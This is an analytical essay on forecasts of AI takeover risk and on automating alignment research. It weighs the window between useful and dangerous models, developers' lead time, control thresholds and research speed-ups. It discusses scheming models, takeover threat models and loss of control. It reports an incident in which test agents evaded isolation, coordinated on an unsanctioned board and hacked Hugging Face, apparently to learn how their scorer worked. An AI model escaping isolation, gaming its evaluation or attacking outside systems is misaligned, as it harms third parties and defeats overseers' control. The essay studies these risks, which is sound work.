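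The study also included a popular question called "Superalignment success". Its expected effect on the superforecasters' estimates was only 0.28% of the theoretical maximum, though this ranked tenth among the 23 questions compared. The measure combines how much an event would change a forecaster's mind with how likely the forecaster thinks it is. A low score could therefore mean that they expected alignment research to fail, even if its success would have changed their estimates. The scenario with high investment and difficult alignment is more informative, because it shows that they stay optimistic even when the problem looks hard.

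### How far the statements fix the dependence share

Six of the ten forecasters or groups sorted here give a numerical estimate. None of the ten gives a second estimate for the case where automated alignment research fails.

We can infer very little about the dependence share from the first number, R, alone. If automating the research does not make things worse, the risk without automation could be anything from R to 100%, so the dependence share could be anything from zero to 1 − R. The lower the estimate, the higher this upper limit. The forecasters' reasons are a better guide to the share.

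| Forecaster | Estimate | Event and conditions | Ceiling on the dependence share from the number alone | What the reasons suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2022) | more than 10% | catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | below 90% | high, if his 2025 argument applies |
| Christiano (2023) | 22% | AI takeover | 78% | unknown |
| Shlegeris (2023) | 10–20% | AI takeover, if developers deploy transformative AI within ten years under the plan he described | 80–90% | moderate |
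| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | about 97% | at most 70%, probably much less |
| Pope and Belrose (2023) | 1% | human extinction from AI | 99% | close to zero |
| Superforecasters in the 2023 survey | 0.25% | human extinction from AI by 2100 | more than 99% | close to zero |

Shlegeris and Greenblatt give conditional estimates, but neither isolates the effect of automated research, which would be part of a serious effort to prevent a takeover. Shlegeris puts the risk at about 10% or about 1%, depending on how slowly and carefully developers proceed. Greenblatt's figures depend on how hard people try to prevent a takeover, and according to Transformer, he says the risk is "very elastic" to that effort.

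The survey by McCaslin and colleagues allows a rough calculation. Assuming that nobody would build an aligned AGI by 2070 without successful automated alignment research, the experts' average risk estimate would rise from 16.8% to about 25% if that research failed, a dependence share of about a third. This share may be too high, because humans might align AGI by themselves, or too low, because a future without aligned AGI might have no AGI at all, which would be safer. Only six experts answered the question, so the result is weak evidence of what forecasters with moderate estimates might say.

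Among these forecasters, those with the lowest estimates rely least on automating alignment research. They think that AI systems are easy to control, that change will be slow, or that extinction is improbable even if alignment is hard. Those who rely on automation most, such as Leike and Carlsmith, expect rapid progress, and they either publish no estimate or have one that predates their main argument. These ten outspoken forecasters are not a representative sample, but their estimates don't support the idea that someone with a very low estimate must be counting on AI to do the research.

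### Do the reasons produce the estimates?

This sorting assumes that forecasters' estimates depend on the reasons they give. A sceptic could object that people settle on an estimate first, because of their temperament or the people around them, and look for reasons afterwards. If so, a forecaster who learned that automated alignment research had failed would find another reason and keep the same estimate.

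Forecasters' failure to converge gives the objection some support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI worked together to find out why. Neither the worried participants nor the sceptics moved much towards the other side. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the risk of an existential catastrophe, and answering one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to close that gap by only about one point. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* notes that estimates of takeover run from under 1% to over 99%, and that people seem to agree only that arguing about them is unproductive.

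The superforecasters in the 2023 survey also had trouble with conditional questions. Some at first gave answers implying that extinction and another event together were more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. They would probably have noticed the contradiction if they had built their totals from such conditional judgements.

The best reply is that where an estimate came from matters less than how the forecaster revises it given new information. Someone might pick 10% by instinct and still raise it sharply after learning that automated alignment research doesn't work. Some forecasters do revise this way. Bentham's Bulldog raised his estimate of the chance that a misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity from 70% to 80% after learning that a capable model could probably run on a personal computer. That change alone raises the product of his five stage probabilities from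 about 2.3% to 2.6%.

The superforecasters give mixed evidence. Several months after the main survey, seven of them worked through sixteen combinations of events and estimated the risk in each. Two then raised their overall estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while five left theirs unchanged. The researchers could not tell whether recent news or the exercise caused the increases.

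The adversarial collaboration also suggests that the sceptics' low estimates don't come only from a general tendency to give low numbers. When the question covered the next thousand years and included a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how soon the harm would come and whether it would be an existential catastrophe.

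A forecaster who claims that a failure of automation would change their estimate is making a prediction about themselves. Recording the conditional estimate now and asking again once the outcome is known would test that prediction. McCaslin and colleagues propose doing this with their participants when the first of their questions resolve in 2030, but none of the questions they put to both groups is about whether AI systems have succeeded at alignment research.

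## How long useful but not yet dangerous models would be available

Forecasters who rely most on automated alignment research also expect rapid progress, so they need AI systems to become useful some time before they become dangerous. The usable window is the period between those two points. The first two of the five conditions for automation to work depend on it.

The window can close in three ways. Models can improve until they can cause a catastrophe. A rival can overtake a leading developer that has slowed down, and then build a dangerous system. Or research can become so fast and hard to follow that people lose track of what their AI systems are doing, perhaps before any model is capable of causing a catastrophe.

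### Where the window opens and closes

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that gives these points names. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of the six authors named in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, also wrote an alignment roadmap to go with the scenario. They call it a very rough draft and ask readers to treat it as internal research notes.

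The roadmap is mainly a plan for a company. Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible developer is in the lead, that its managers will slow down for several months if they have to, and that a rival would overtake it within one to twelve months.

Their first threshold is initial transformative AI, meaning a system that either makes labour in AI research and development more than three times as productive or can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025. They think AI systems below this threshold are too weak to pose major existential risks directly or to transform safety research. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an earlier plan for an imaginary AI company, also has its turning point at a threefold speed-up.

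Developers may already be close to this threshold. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, but the threshold is defined by labour, not the pace of progress. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so tripling the labour should less than triple the pace. A pace nearly twice as fast could therefore correspond to a threefold gain in labour, though nobody can convert one figure into the other precisely.

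The second threshold is Min-H, short for "minimum handoff". A system at Min-H has enough general ability for a handoff to go well if it were also sufficiently aligned. It must at least be able to automate AI research and development and the continuing technical work on safety. Min-H measures only ability, so a scheming system could reach it too. Larsen guesses that AI at Min-H would be speeding up AI research by between 5 and 100 times. He gives an 80% chance that the speedup falls in that range and says he is "pretty uncertain".

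The third threshold is Max-C, the "maximum controllable AI". Above it, either a system is too capable for a developer's precautions to hold, or the precautions are too burdensome for the useful work the developer gets in return. Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to be higher than Min-H but are not sure. If Max-C were lower, a developer would have to rely on systems it could not control before it had any fit for a handoff.

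The window most naturally ends at Max-C, but that endpoint depends on how careful the developer is. Greenblatt and Larsen expect scheming to become a serious concern at about the same time as initial transformative AI. From then on, a scheming system could do serious harm if nobody took precautions. If the window included only models that would be harmless in anyone's hands, it might therefore be almost empty. The plan needs the window from initial transformative AI to Max-C, which would be shorter for a careless developer.

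### Why the roadmap would pause at Min-H

A developer can use its lead time only once, so it has to choose when to stop making its models more capable. Greenblatt and Larsen would normally stop at Min-H. Better models speed up safety research more, so a month's pause yields more research if it comes later. Researchers can also learn more about dangerous systems by studying models that are more like those systems.

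This reasoning assumes that risk is fairly low before Min-H compared with after it. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some danger of losing control before Min-H because they think more time at Min-H lowers the total risk for a company in this position.

They would not normally go further before the handoff, because they expect human understanding to hold the research back by then. People would have to slow smarter systems down until humans understood the results well enough to know the results were right.

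A developer deciding how long to pause has to weigh the value of another month of preparation against the risk that a rival catches up. It can't use its whole lead, because after a handoff the AI systems also need time to align their successors. Redwood's estimate of a better than 90% chance after a good handoff assumed about a month for this. If it kept back one month, a developer with a six-month lead could pause for five months, and a developer with a one-month lead couldn't pause at all.

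Some circumstances would change the stopping point. A developer with an unusually long lead could pause before Min-H and still have enough time left when it got there. So could a developer whose security is so poor that rivals advance mainly by stealing its models, because pausing would slow the rivals too and the developer would lose almost none of its lead. A developer might go beyond Min-H if the research were limited more by the systems' abilities than by people's understanding, or if it had strong reasons to believe that somewhat smarter systems would not scheme either.

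Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to behave this way. They think companies will probably increase capabilities too quickly, past both Min-H and Max-C, and hand over responsibility too late because they want to keep people involved. The handoff would then happen without anyone deciding on it, as people became too slow to follow what was going on.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a similar worry. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, because progress would be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for people to understand. Losing track of the research would make the other two dangers worse, because people who can't follow it are also likely to miss the moment when a model becomes dangerous and will find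 it hard to judge whether they can safely let a rival catch up.

### How fast the window passes

The time between useful and dangerous models depends on how much more capable the dangerous ones are, and on how quickly capability grows. One measure of capability is task length: how long a task would take a skilled human, for the longest tasks a model can usually complete. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can handle tasks k times as long as those it could handle when it first became useful. Then:

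window = doubling time × log₂(k)

If k is 12, a value chosen only for illustration, task length has to double about 3.6 times. The window would last about 14 months if task length doubles every four months, and about 7 months if it doubles every two.

| Dangerous task length divided by useful task length (k) | Doublings needed | Window at one doubling every four months | Window at one doubling every two months |
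|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | none: danger comes 4 months earlier | none: danger comes 2 months earlier |
| 1 | 0 | none | none |
| 3 | 1.6 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 12 | 3.6 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 48 | 5.6 | 22 months | 11 months |

Nobody has measured k, and task length may be a poor guide to danger. But the estimated window is fairly insensitive to errors in k. If k were 48 instead of 12, the window would be only about one and a half times as long. Errors in the doubling time matter more, because the window is directly proportional to it.

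The doubling time would probably also fall during the window, since useful models speed up the development of their successors. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took three quarters as long as the one before, the window would shrink from 14 months to about 10.

Forecasters disagree widely about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a February 2025 interview, Greenblatt gave a 25–50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within four to eight years. He thought full automation might lead to five or six orders of magnitude of progress in one year, which he considered crazy but could not rule out. If progress were ten times as fast as one doubling every four months, each doubling would take about 12 days, and with k at 12 the window would last about six weeks.

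If AI transforms the economy over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the same ratio could mean a window of many years, but forecasters who expect this hardly need one. Those who expect faster progress rely on the window more, and for them it is shorter.

### Lead time and Plans A to E

Pausing lengthens the window. Suppose a developer with a six-month lead pauses for five months just before its models would become dangerous, keeping one month of its lead in reserve. If k is 12 and task length doubles every four months, the developer has about 19 months of useful models, and the pause makes up about a quarter of that time. If task length doubles every 12 days instead, it has a little over six months, and the pause makes up more than three quarters of that time.

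In a fast takeoff, most of the usable time depends on the developer being willing and able to stop. A six-month lead still allows a slowdown of roughly six months if the rival goes through the same stages at the same pace. The lead shrinks if the rival can copy the leader's methods or steal its models.

Some developers may not be willing to stop for that long. *What's the short timeline plan?* assumes a company that believes it will build AGI by 2027 and will not accept a delay of more than three months. Anthropic's actual rule requires a wait of only 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one.

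In his 2025 post, Greenblatt set out five plans that differ in how much political will they need and how much time they would provide for safety work.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for American developers | 1–3 years |
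| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead on reducing misalignment risk | 2–9 months, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company that is otherwise not much interested | No agreed slowdown; the team uses a limited share of the computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none; the priority is to build political will |

He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He concludes that people working to reduce the risk should focus on Plans C and D, where staff and managers at AI companies matter most. These plans also leave automated alignment research less time to succeed than any other plan except Plan E.

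The gap between the two figures also reflects every other kind of effort, so it doesn't measure the value of a long window alone. To isolate the effect of automation, Greenblatt would have to estimate the risk under each plan twice, with and without AI labour for alignment, keeping everything else the same.

Greenblatt and Larsen write in the roadmap that for Plan C, in which a responsible company spends its whole lead on safety, "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", because the company would have too little time and too few resources for a high degree of safety. If they mean a chance of more than 50%, Plan C belongs in the upper half of Greenblatt's range. But the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability below 50%, and "arguably" weakens the claim further. They also think that what companies actually do will be much less reasonable than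 Plan C.

This counts against low estimates that assume a leading company will align its successor models during a lead of a few months. Two people who take automated alignment research seriously and have planned its use in detail consider takeover a leading possibility even under a responsible company.

A direct estimate of how the chance of success rises with lead time would help. Larsen has written that he and his colleagues were preparing to survey the thinkers they most respect on this question about how the likelihood of solving alignment changes with the number of years developers spend on it during takeoff. He expects that having years or decades of lead time, rather than none, would raise the likelihood substantially. Such a survey would separate the effect of time from that of political will better than Plans A to E do, but respondents would still have to say how much of the work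 they expected AI to do.

A long window also depends on politics. *AI 2040* adapts the earlier plans. Its Plan A, according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is a deal between the US and China to slow development, with joint control of the chip supply and inspections of data centres. Plan B is to sabotage other countries' projects to gain time, and a new Plan S is to shut development down completely. Zvi thinks the world is mostly still on Plan D, which the scenario treats as a race to superintelligence.

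In their introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe Plan A as replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower and more open development. The plan would ban rapid intelligence explosions, in which automated AI research quickly drives up capabilities. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its proponents think people can slow superintelligence down until the world is ready, but can't prevent it for good.

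Larsen has run several war games of an agreement like this and reports that it often breaks down. This is one reason he prefers a ten-year pause to a thirty-year one, during which governments could change their minds or new competitors could appear. It is also a reason not to count on the full ten years. If the agreement collapsed after four years, developers might start racing again with better chips and more capable models than they had when they stopped.

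### Using the window to make it longer

In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues that people can use AI labour to improve their position as well as to solve technical problems. He describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI systems help build still better ones. In the other, AI systems strengthen society's protections against dangerous AI, which include progress on safety techniques and the ability to evaluate risks and hold development back. The plan works if the second loop can keep up with the first or slow it down.

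Carlsmith calls the usable window the "sweet spot", the range of capability in which AI systems can do a great deal to strengthen the protections but cannot yet disempower humanity. The upper end of this range can rise, because better protections make humanity harder to disempower. For example, a model that could have caused a catastrophe by attacking badly defended computer networks might fail once other AI systems have found and fixed the weaknesses.

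In the earlier example, if better defences doubled the task length at which models become dangerous, the window would last four months longer at the slower pace and two months longer at the faster one. If defences raised that length as fast as the models improved, the window would never close. Defences probably can't keep up indefinitely, since people take time to install them, but even a partial effect would lengthen the window.

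Greenblatt and Larsen also prioritise buying time. They would have AI systems design ways for countries to check one another's data centres, search for secret projects, and produce demonstrations of the danger that might persuade governments to act. Success could move a company from Plan C towards Plan B or even Plan A. They think much of the work on checking agreements is easy to test, for example by having one team try to cheat while another tries to catch it. They also list weapons research, which could extend a country's lead, but call it obviously dangerous, partly because AI systems might take control of the weapons.

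None of this work is alignment research, so a forecaster might expect AI labour to lower the risk a great deal but expect little from automated alignment research. That forecaster's dependence share would be low. The two kinds of labour are still connected, because extra time helps a developer most when its alignment research is making progress.

Time would also matter if the handoff looked impossible. One alternative is whole brain emulation, which Carlsmith also considers. The roadmap's guess, made with very low confidence, is that this would take three to five years after fairly powerful AI arrives, given an enormous and well-funded effort. That is longer than most of the range for Plan B and far longer than a company's lead under Plan C. Only something like Plan A would comfortably leave enough time.

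### The case that there is no window

Many supporters of a complete shutdown doubt that the window exists. They tend to think that an AI system able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous and untrustworthy to use. In the earlier example, k would then be one or less, and careful scheduling would not help.

The case rests on how much the abilities needed for alignment research overlap with those that would make a system dangerous. A system that worked out how to align an AI smarter than its developers would have to understand how such AIs form goals and how they might deceive the people testing them. It would also have to pursue a difficult project for a long time without detailed instructions. A system with those abilities would have much of what it needed to deceive its own developers and carry out a long plan against them.

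Carlsmith argues that any system capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. If he is right, useful systems arrive no later than dangerous ones, but the argument doesn't show how much earlier they arrive, if at all. Sceptics claim the converse, that any system good enough for the hard research must already be dangerous. Both claims could be true, and then there would be no period when models are useful but not yet dangerous. To show that there would be such a period, Carlsmith also needs to claim that AI systems can do the research some time before they can cause a loss of control.

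One reply is that developers can get a lot from systems that can't do the hardest parts of alignment research. AI systems could run experiments, test detection methods and write software, leaving human researchers free to think about the rest. Larsen thinks people could plausibly get work that matters for humanity's survival out of AI systems they don't trust, but he isn't confident of this and doesn't claim that it would probably be enough. He also thinks whether a system is "superhuman" is the wrong test, because people might be able to manage moderately superhuman systems, particularly in certain fields.

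If this reply is correct, the sceptics are still partly right, because AI systems that leave the hard parts to humans have not taken over alignment research in the sense the plan requires. During the window, these systems would make human researchers more productive, and the reduction in risk would depend on how long people needed for the parts that only they could do.

Another reply is that taking over the world requires abilities that research does not. A system might be excellent at AI theory and still be unable to manipulate officials, break into well-defended networks or organise a physical operation. Research and deception might also overlap less than it seems, since human researchers write about deception without being especially good at it. But a system could just as well learn to break into networks long before it learned to do original theory.

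Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises an objection that would apply even if the window were long. In comments that Zvi quotes, he predicts that humans working with AI systems on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should push on to superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to accept it. Extra time would not settle whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, and so whether they could trust the results.

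Still, Soares calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and thinks Plan A might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to a shutdown. In his view, the window could be useful even if automated alignment research failed, as long as people took the failure as a warning. If the research failed, Larsen would instead use the extra years to make humans more intelligent.

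### Uneven skills and the evidence from 2026

AI systems improve at some skills faster than others, which can make the period when they are useful but not yet dangerous start later and end sooner. Their usefulness for alignment research depends heavily on the weakest skill the research requires, while their danger depends more on their strongest harmful skill. Carlsmith counts this uneven progress among the practical obstacles to using AI for AI safety.

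Suppose the window would be 14 months long, with task length doubling every four months. Now suppose models are slow to learn the judgement that conceptual research needs and reach the useful level two doublings late, but are unusually good at hacking and become dangerous one doubling early. The window then opens eight months late and closes four months early, which leaves a little over two months. If task length doubled every two months instead, the window would last about five weeks. The window would be longer than expected if research skills were ahead and dangerous ones behind.

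Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about the slow end. They expect the main obstacle to a handoff to be open-ended, hard-to-check conceptual work in AI safety and philosophy. If AI systems are comparatively bad at this work, they may already be speeding up the rest of AI research enormously by the time they reach Min-H. The developer would then have to stop when stopping was hardest, because its models would be improving very quickly and its rivals would probably be close behind.

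Two assessments that OpenAI published in September 2026 suggest the unfavourable order. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level of its framework for dangerous capabilities. A few days later it announced that its systems had reached the level of a research intern. By its own account, its models had reached the top of its danger scale in one field while they still needed people to direct their research.

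The two ratings use different scales, so the gap between them can't be converted into months. OpenAI also made both assessments itself. A Critical rating in cybersecurity doesn't mean that a model can take over the world, because holding on to power against organised resistance takes more than breaking into computers. The ratings therefore don't show that the period of useful but not yet dangerous models has ended, but they are evidence against any estimate that assumes all dangerous skills will arrive after the research skills.

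Two months earlier, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

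The attack is weak evidence of scheming, since the agents were being tested on hacking and were apparently trying to do well. It is better evidence that people can lose track of what their AI agents are doing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on 16 July. In a takeoff with one doubling every 12 days, the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery would be more than half a doubling.

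Kokotajlo treats the attack as a warning, and told 80,000 Hours that future AI systems with longer-term goals would fail far more ambitiously. The agents in July had a narrow aim, and defenders found the breach within days. A system that wanted to keep its access and understood that people would look for it would have had more reason to hide.

Models may also continue to be better at hacking than at alignment research. An attack on a computer system either works or doesn't, so developers can reward a model for success many thousands of times during training. Conceptual alignment research has no such test. If training keeps favouring skills that are easy to score, models will keep learning dangerous skills like hacking early. They should also learn early to do the alignment research that experiments can check, so the period when models are useful but not yet dangerous may be reasonably long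 for that research and very short for conceptual research.

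## How much alignment work AI systems would do in that time

A long window helps only if AI systems do a lot of alignment research in it. A rough estimate of how much they would do has three factors:

alignment work = window length × share × speed-up

The share is the fraction of the developer's AI labour and computing power that goes to alignment. The speed-up is how many times faster the developer's research goes with AI than with its human staff alone. If the window is measured in years, the result is the number of years the developer's whole research staff would need to do the same work without AI.

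Suppose a company has always put 5% of its research effort into alignment, and AI then makes all of its research four times as fast for six months. If alignment keeps its 5% share, the company does as much alignment work in those six months as it used to do in two years. As long as the share stays the same, this result depends only on the length of the period and the size of the speed-up. But if the share fell to 1%, the company would do less than five months' worth of alignment work at its old rate, which is less than it would have done in the same six months without AI and with the share still at 5%.

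### What limits the speed-up

However fast AI systems work, a project still has to wait for the steps they can't speed up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall effect:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the work that AI systems take over, and s is how many times faster than humans they do it.

Suppose a project would take human researchers 100 days, and AI systems can do 80 days' worth of it 20 times as fast. The AI systems' share would then take four days and the rest would still take 20, so the project would be finished in 24 days, about 4.2 times as fast as before. At that rate, a six-month window would yield about two years of work. If AI systems did the whole project at 20 times the speed, the same window would yield ten years of work.

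| Fraction automated (p) | Speed-up if s = 5 | Speed-up if s = 20 | Speed-up if s = 100 | Highest possible speed-up | Work done in six months if s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 year |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 | 2.1 years |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 | 5.1 years |
| 100% | 5 | 20 | 100 | no limit | 10 years |

If AI systems automate 80% of the work, increasing their speed from 20 to 100 times human speed raises the overall speed-up by only about 15%. The overall speed-up more than doubles if they automate 95% of the work instead of 80%. A forecaster who expects a huge amount of alignment research from AI should therefore think mostly about what would be left for humans to do.

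The formula is approximate because researchers change how they work when some steps take much less effort. If experiments took almost no effort, a team could run twenty instead of spending a week deciding which one to run, so the real speed-up could be higher. But AI systems can also create work for people. If checking the AI's results added ten days, the 100-day project would take 34 days instead of 24, and the speed-up would fall to 2.9.

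Computing power is one likely bottleneck, because automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If experiments are essential to progress, adding a million automated researchers would mostly leave more of them waiting for chips. Computing power would limit progress less if skilled researchers could make do with fewer or smaller experiments. Economists have tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing power in AI research, but the results were inconclusive.

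This may hold back alignment research less than capabilities research, since testing a detection method on an existing model takes far less compute than training a new one. But if ordinary training produced scheming models, researchers might have to train large models many times, in different ways, to find out how to avoid it. Adding researchers would not shorten these experiments, because learning whether a fault that appears early in training survives to the end requires letting the training finish.

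Human judgement is the bottleneck AI companies talk about most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. To measure how fast this is changing, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the human had done. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and its best in April 2026 won 64%.

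These moments favour the models, because Anthropic picked ones where the human had chosen poorly. In 127 other moments, where the human's next step was already strong, the models suggested a better one only about 20% of the time. The results suggest that a model could help a researcher avoid many detours, but they give little reason to let it direct the research alone.

Anthropic argues that progress could speed up greatly even if models never acquired good research judgement. People would spend most of their time setting the direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. By Amdahl's law, that would allow a more than tenfold speed-up. But this counts only labour, not the time spent waiting for chips or for people to check the results. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code.

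Cunningham and colleagues show how such a bottleneck could produce a short burst of progress that then stalls. In their example, training a model requires two algorithms, and AI can improve only one. Progress is fast at first, but as the improved algorithm becomes very cheap to run, nearly all the remaining cost lies in the other one. Something similar could happen in alignment if AI systems became excellent at testing models for known faults while people were still slow to work out which faults to look for.

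### The share a company would give to alignment

Critics of the plan to automate alignment research doubt that companies would assign much AI labour to it, since most of their human researchers work on capabilities. They argue that if it made sense to assign most human-level AI systems to alignment, it should also make sense to assign most of the human researchers to it now.

A company could answer that today's models are far from dangerous, so it should concentrate on capabilities now and move to safety when models become nearly dangerous. The critics think a company's present behaviour is better evidence than its promise to change later. A company that intends to put safety first at the most difficult moment could show it now, when doing so requires less sacrifice.

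But their argument doesn't show that alignment research would fall behind. If a company kept 5% of its effort on alignment and AI sped up all research equally, alignment and capabilities would speed up by the same factor. The constant share is a problem mainly if 5% was too little to begin with, or if AI speeds up capabilities research more.

OpenAI made the best-known promise about this share in 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team. According to Fortune (2024), about half a dozen people familiar with the team said that OpenAI never kept the promise, and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips even though the team's total never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

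It was also unclear what OpenAI had promised. Quartz reports that one of these people said the company had never settled whether the team would get 20% or 5% each year for four years. Even under the more generous reading, if the pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, its share would have shrunk as the company grew. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year. If OpenAI's supply grew at that rate, a fifth of its computing power in 2023 would have been about 6% of the total a year later and less than 2% after two years.

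The reports that the company broke its pledge rely on anonymous sources, and one company's conduct in 2023 and 2024 is a small sample. Still, the company had publicly committed to a specific number, and it did so under less pressure than it would face during a takeoff.

More recent evidence on the share is thin. OpenAI has since broken up another group, which worked on safe and trustworthy AI development. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, it moved the remaining six or seven members to other parts of the company, where a spokesperson said they were doing similar work. The company described this as a routine reorganisation, and its treatment of such a small group is almost no evidence of how it would use thousands of AI researchers. Outsiders cannot easily estimate the share, because Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power AI companies use to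 run models as researchers, on any subject.

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if the companies' plans fail, the most likely reason is that they never redirect much AI labour to safety. She considers this more likely than alignment proving extremely hard. She suggested that a company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable human researchers might put only 100 of them on safety. That could still be more safety labour than it had before, but it would be a thousandth of the total while everything else sped up.

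Cotra proposes preparing now so that, when AI begins to automate AI research, companies can move as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to protecting people from it. This would include alignment research, finding and fixing weaknesses in computer systems, and defending against engineered diseases. In her view, a company or government could choose any point between the default, where nearly all AI labour goes into more capable AI, and a complete pause, where none does. Some of the labour could also go into making the models better at protective work that they were still bad at.

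Cotra worries about a plan that relies on companies changing direction abruptly, because large organisations rarely do. A company could easily spend much of a short window arguing about whether it was time to switch. She wants companies to steadily raise the share of AI labour they devote to safety as their models improve, so that the final increase is smaller. She also wants to know how they divide human labour, AI labour and work on adapting models between safety and capabilities.

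A company that was alone in redirecting its AI labour to safety research would risk losing its lead, so Cotra hopes that clear signs of a takeoff would prompt companies to act together. But she thinks an agreement among them to spend half their computing power on safety would probably break antitrust law. A legal requirement would have to define safety research, and regulators would need deep technical knowledge to check that a company was doing it.

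A funder outside the companies could also pay for AI labour, adding to whatever share the companies chose. Cotra suggests that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker she advises, may have to shift from paying researchers' salaries to paying for computing power. It would need access to models that a leading company might keep for itself, and chips might be very expensive by then. It could prepare for higher prices by buying chips in advance or investing in companies that make them.

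How much alignment's share of AI labour matters also depends on the bottlenecks. Suppose that AI systems can do 80% of alignment work, and that with a certain amount of AI labour they do this part 20 times as fast as people. If their speed changes in proportion to the labour, cutting the labour by three quarters would reduce the overall speed-up from 4.2 to 2.8, while quadrupling it would raise the speed-up only to about 4.8. Beyond a certain point, more AI labour helps little unless the company also gives alignment more people to judge the work and more computing power for experiments.

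### Whether capabilities research would speed up more

AI that speeds up capabilities research also shortens the window. If alignment's share stays the same and the developer never pauses, the amount of alignment work done before models become dangerous is:

alignment work = window at the old pace × (alignment speed-up / capabilities speed-up)

A window that would last 14 months at the old pace shrinks to about six weeks if AI makes capabilities research 10.3 times as fast. If AI makes alignment research only 4.2 times as fast, researchers get less than six months' worth of alignment work done in that window. If both speed up equally, researchers get 14 months' worth done, however large the speedup.

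A pause changes this because capabilities stop improving while alignment research continues at full speed. If alignment research runs at 4.2 times its old pace, a five-month pause adds about 21 months of work, more than three times what the rest of the window would add. A forecaster who expects capabilities research to speed up more than alignment research should therefore be relying heavily on a pause.

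The main reason to expect this is that capabilities results are easier to measure, which makes it easier to train AI systems to produce them. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making trained models run more efficiently, and less with work that is harder to check, such as designing new models. AI has improved quickly at the first kind of task in a test by Anthropic, which asks each new model to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped the program up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the test does not measure how much faster real training would become.

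But much safety research is close to ordinary machine learning, so AI should speed up both by similar amounts. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her friends who already get big speed-ups from AI are safety researchers who work on alignment and on ways to use models safely without fully trusting them. She expects AI to lag in fields that look less like programming, such as moral philosophy and policy design.

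Capabilities research also needs judgement that is hard to measure. If people can't tell whether an AI system's research plan is good, capabilities work will slow along with alignment work, and companies have strong financial reasons to solve the problem. Their solutions might carry over to alignment, though perhaps too late in the window to help much.

Shortages of computing power could also slow capabilities research more. If they left AI able to take over only 60% of that work, still at 20 times human speed, the research would go about 2.3 times as fast, and the 14-month window would yield about 25 months of alignment work instead of less than six. The disagreement is largely about whether human judgement limits alignment research more than computing power limits capabilities research, and there is no good measurement of either limit.

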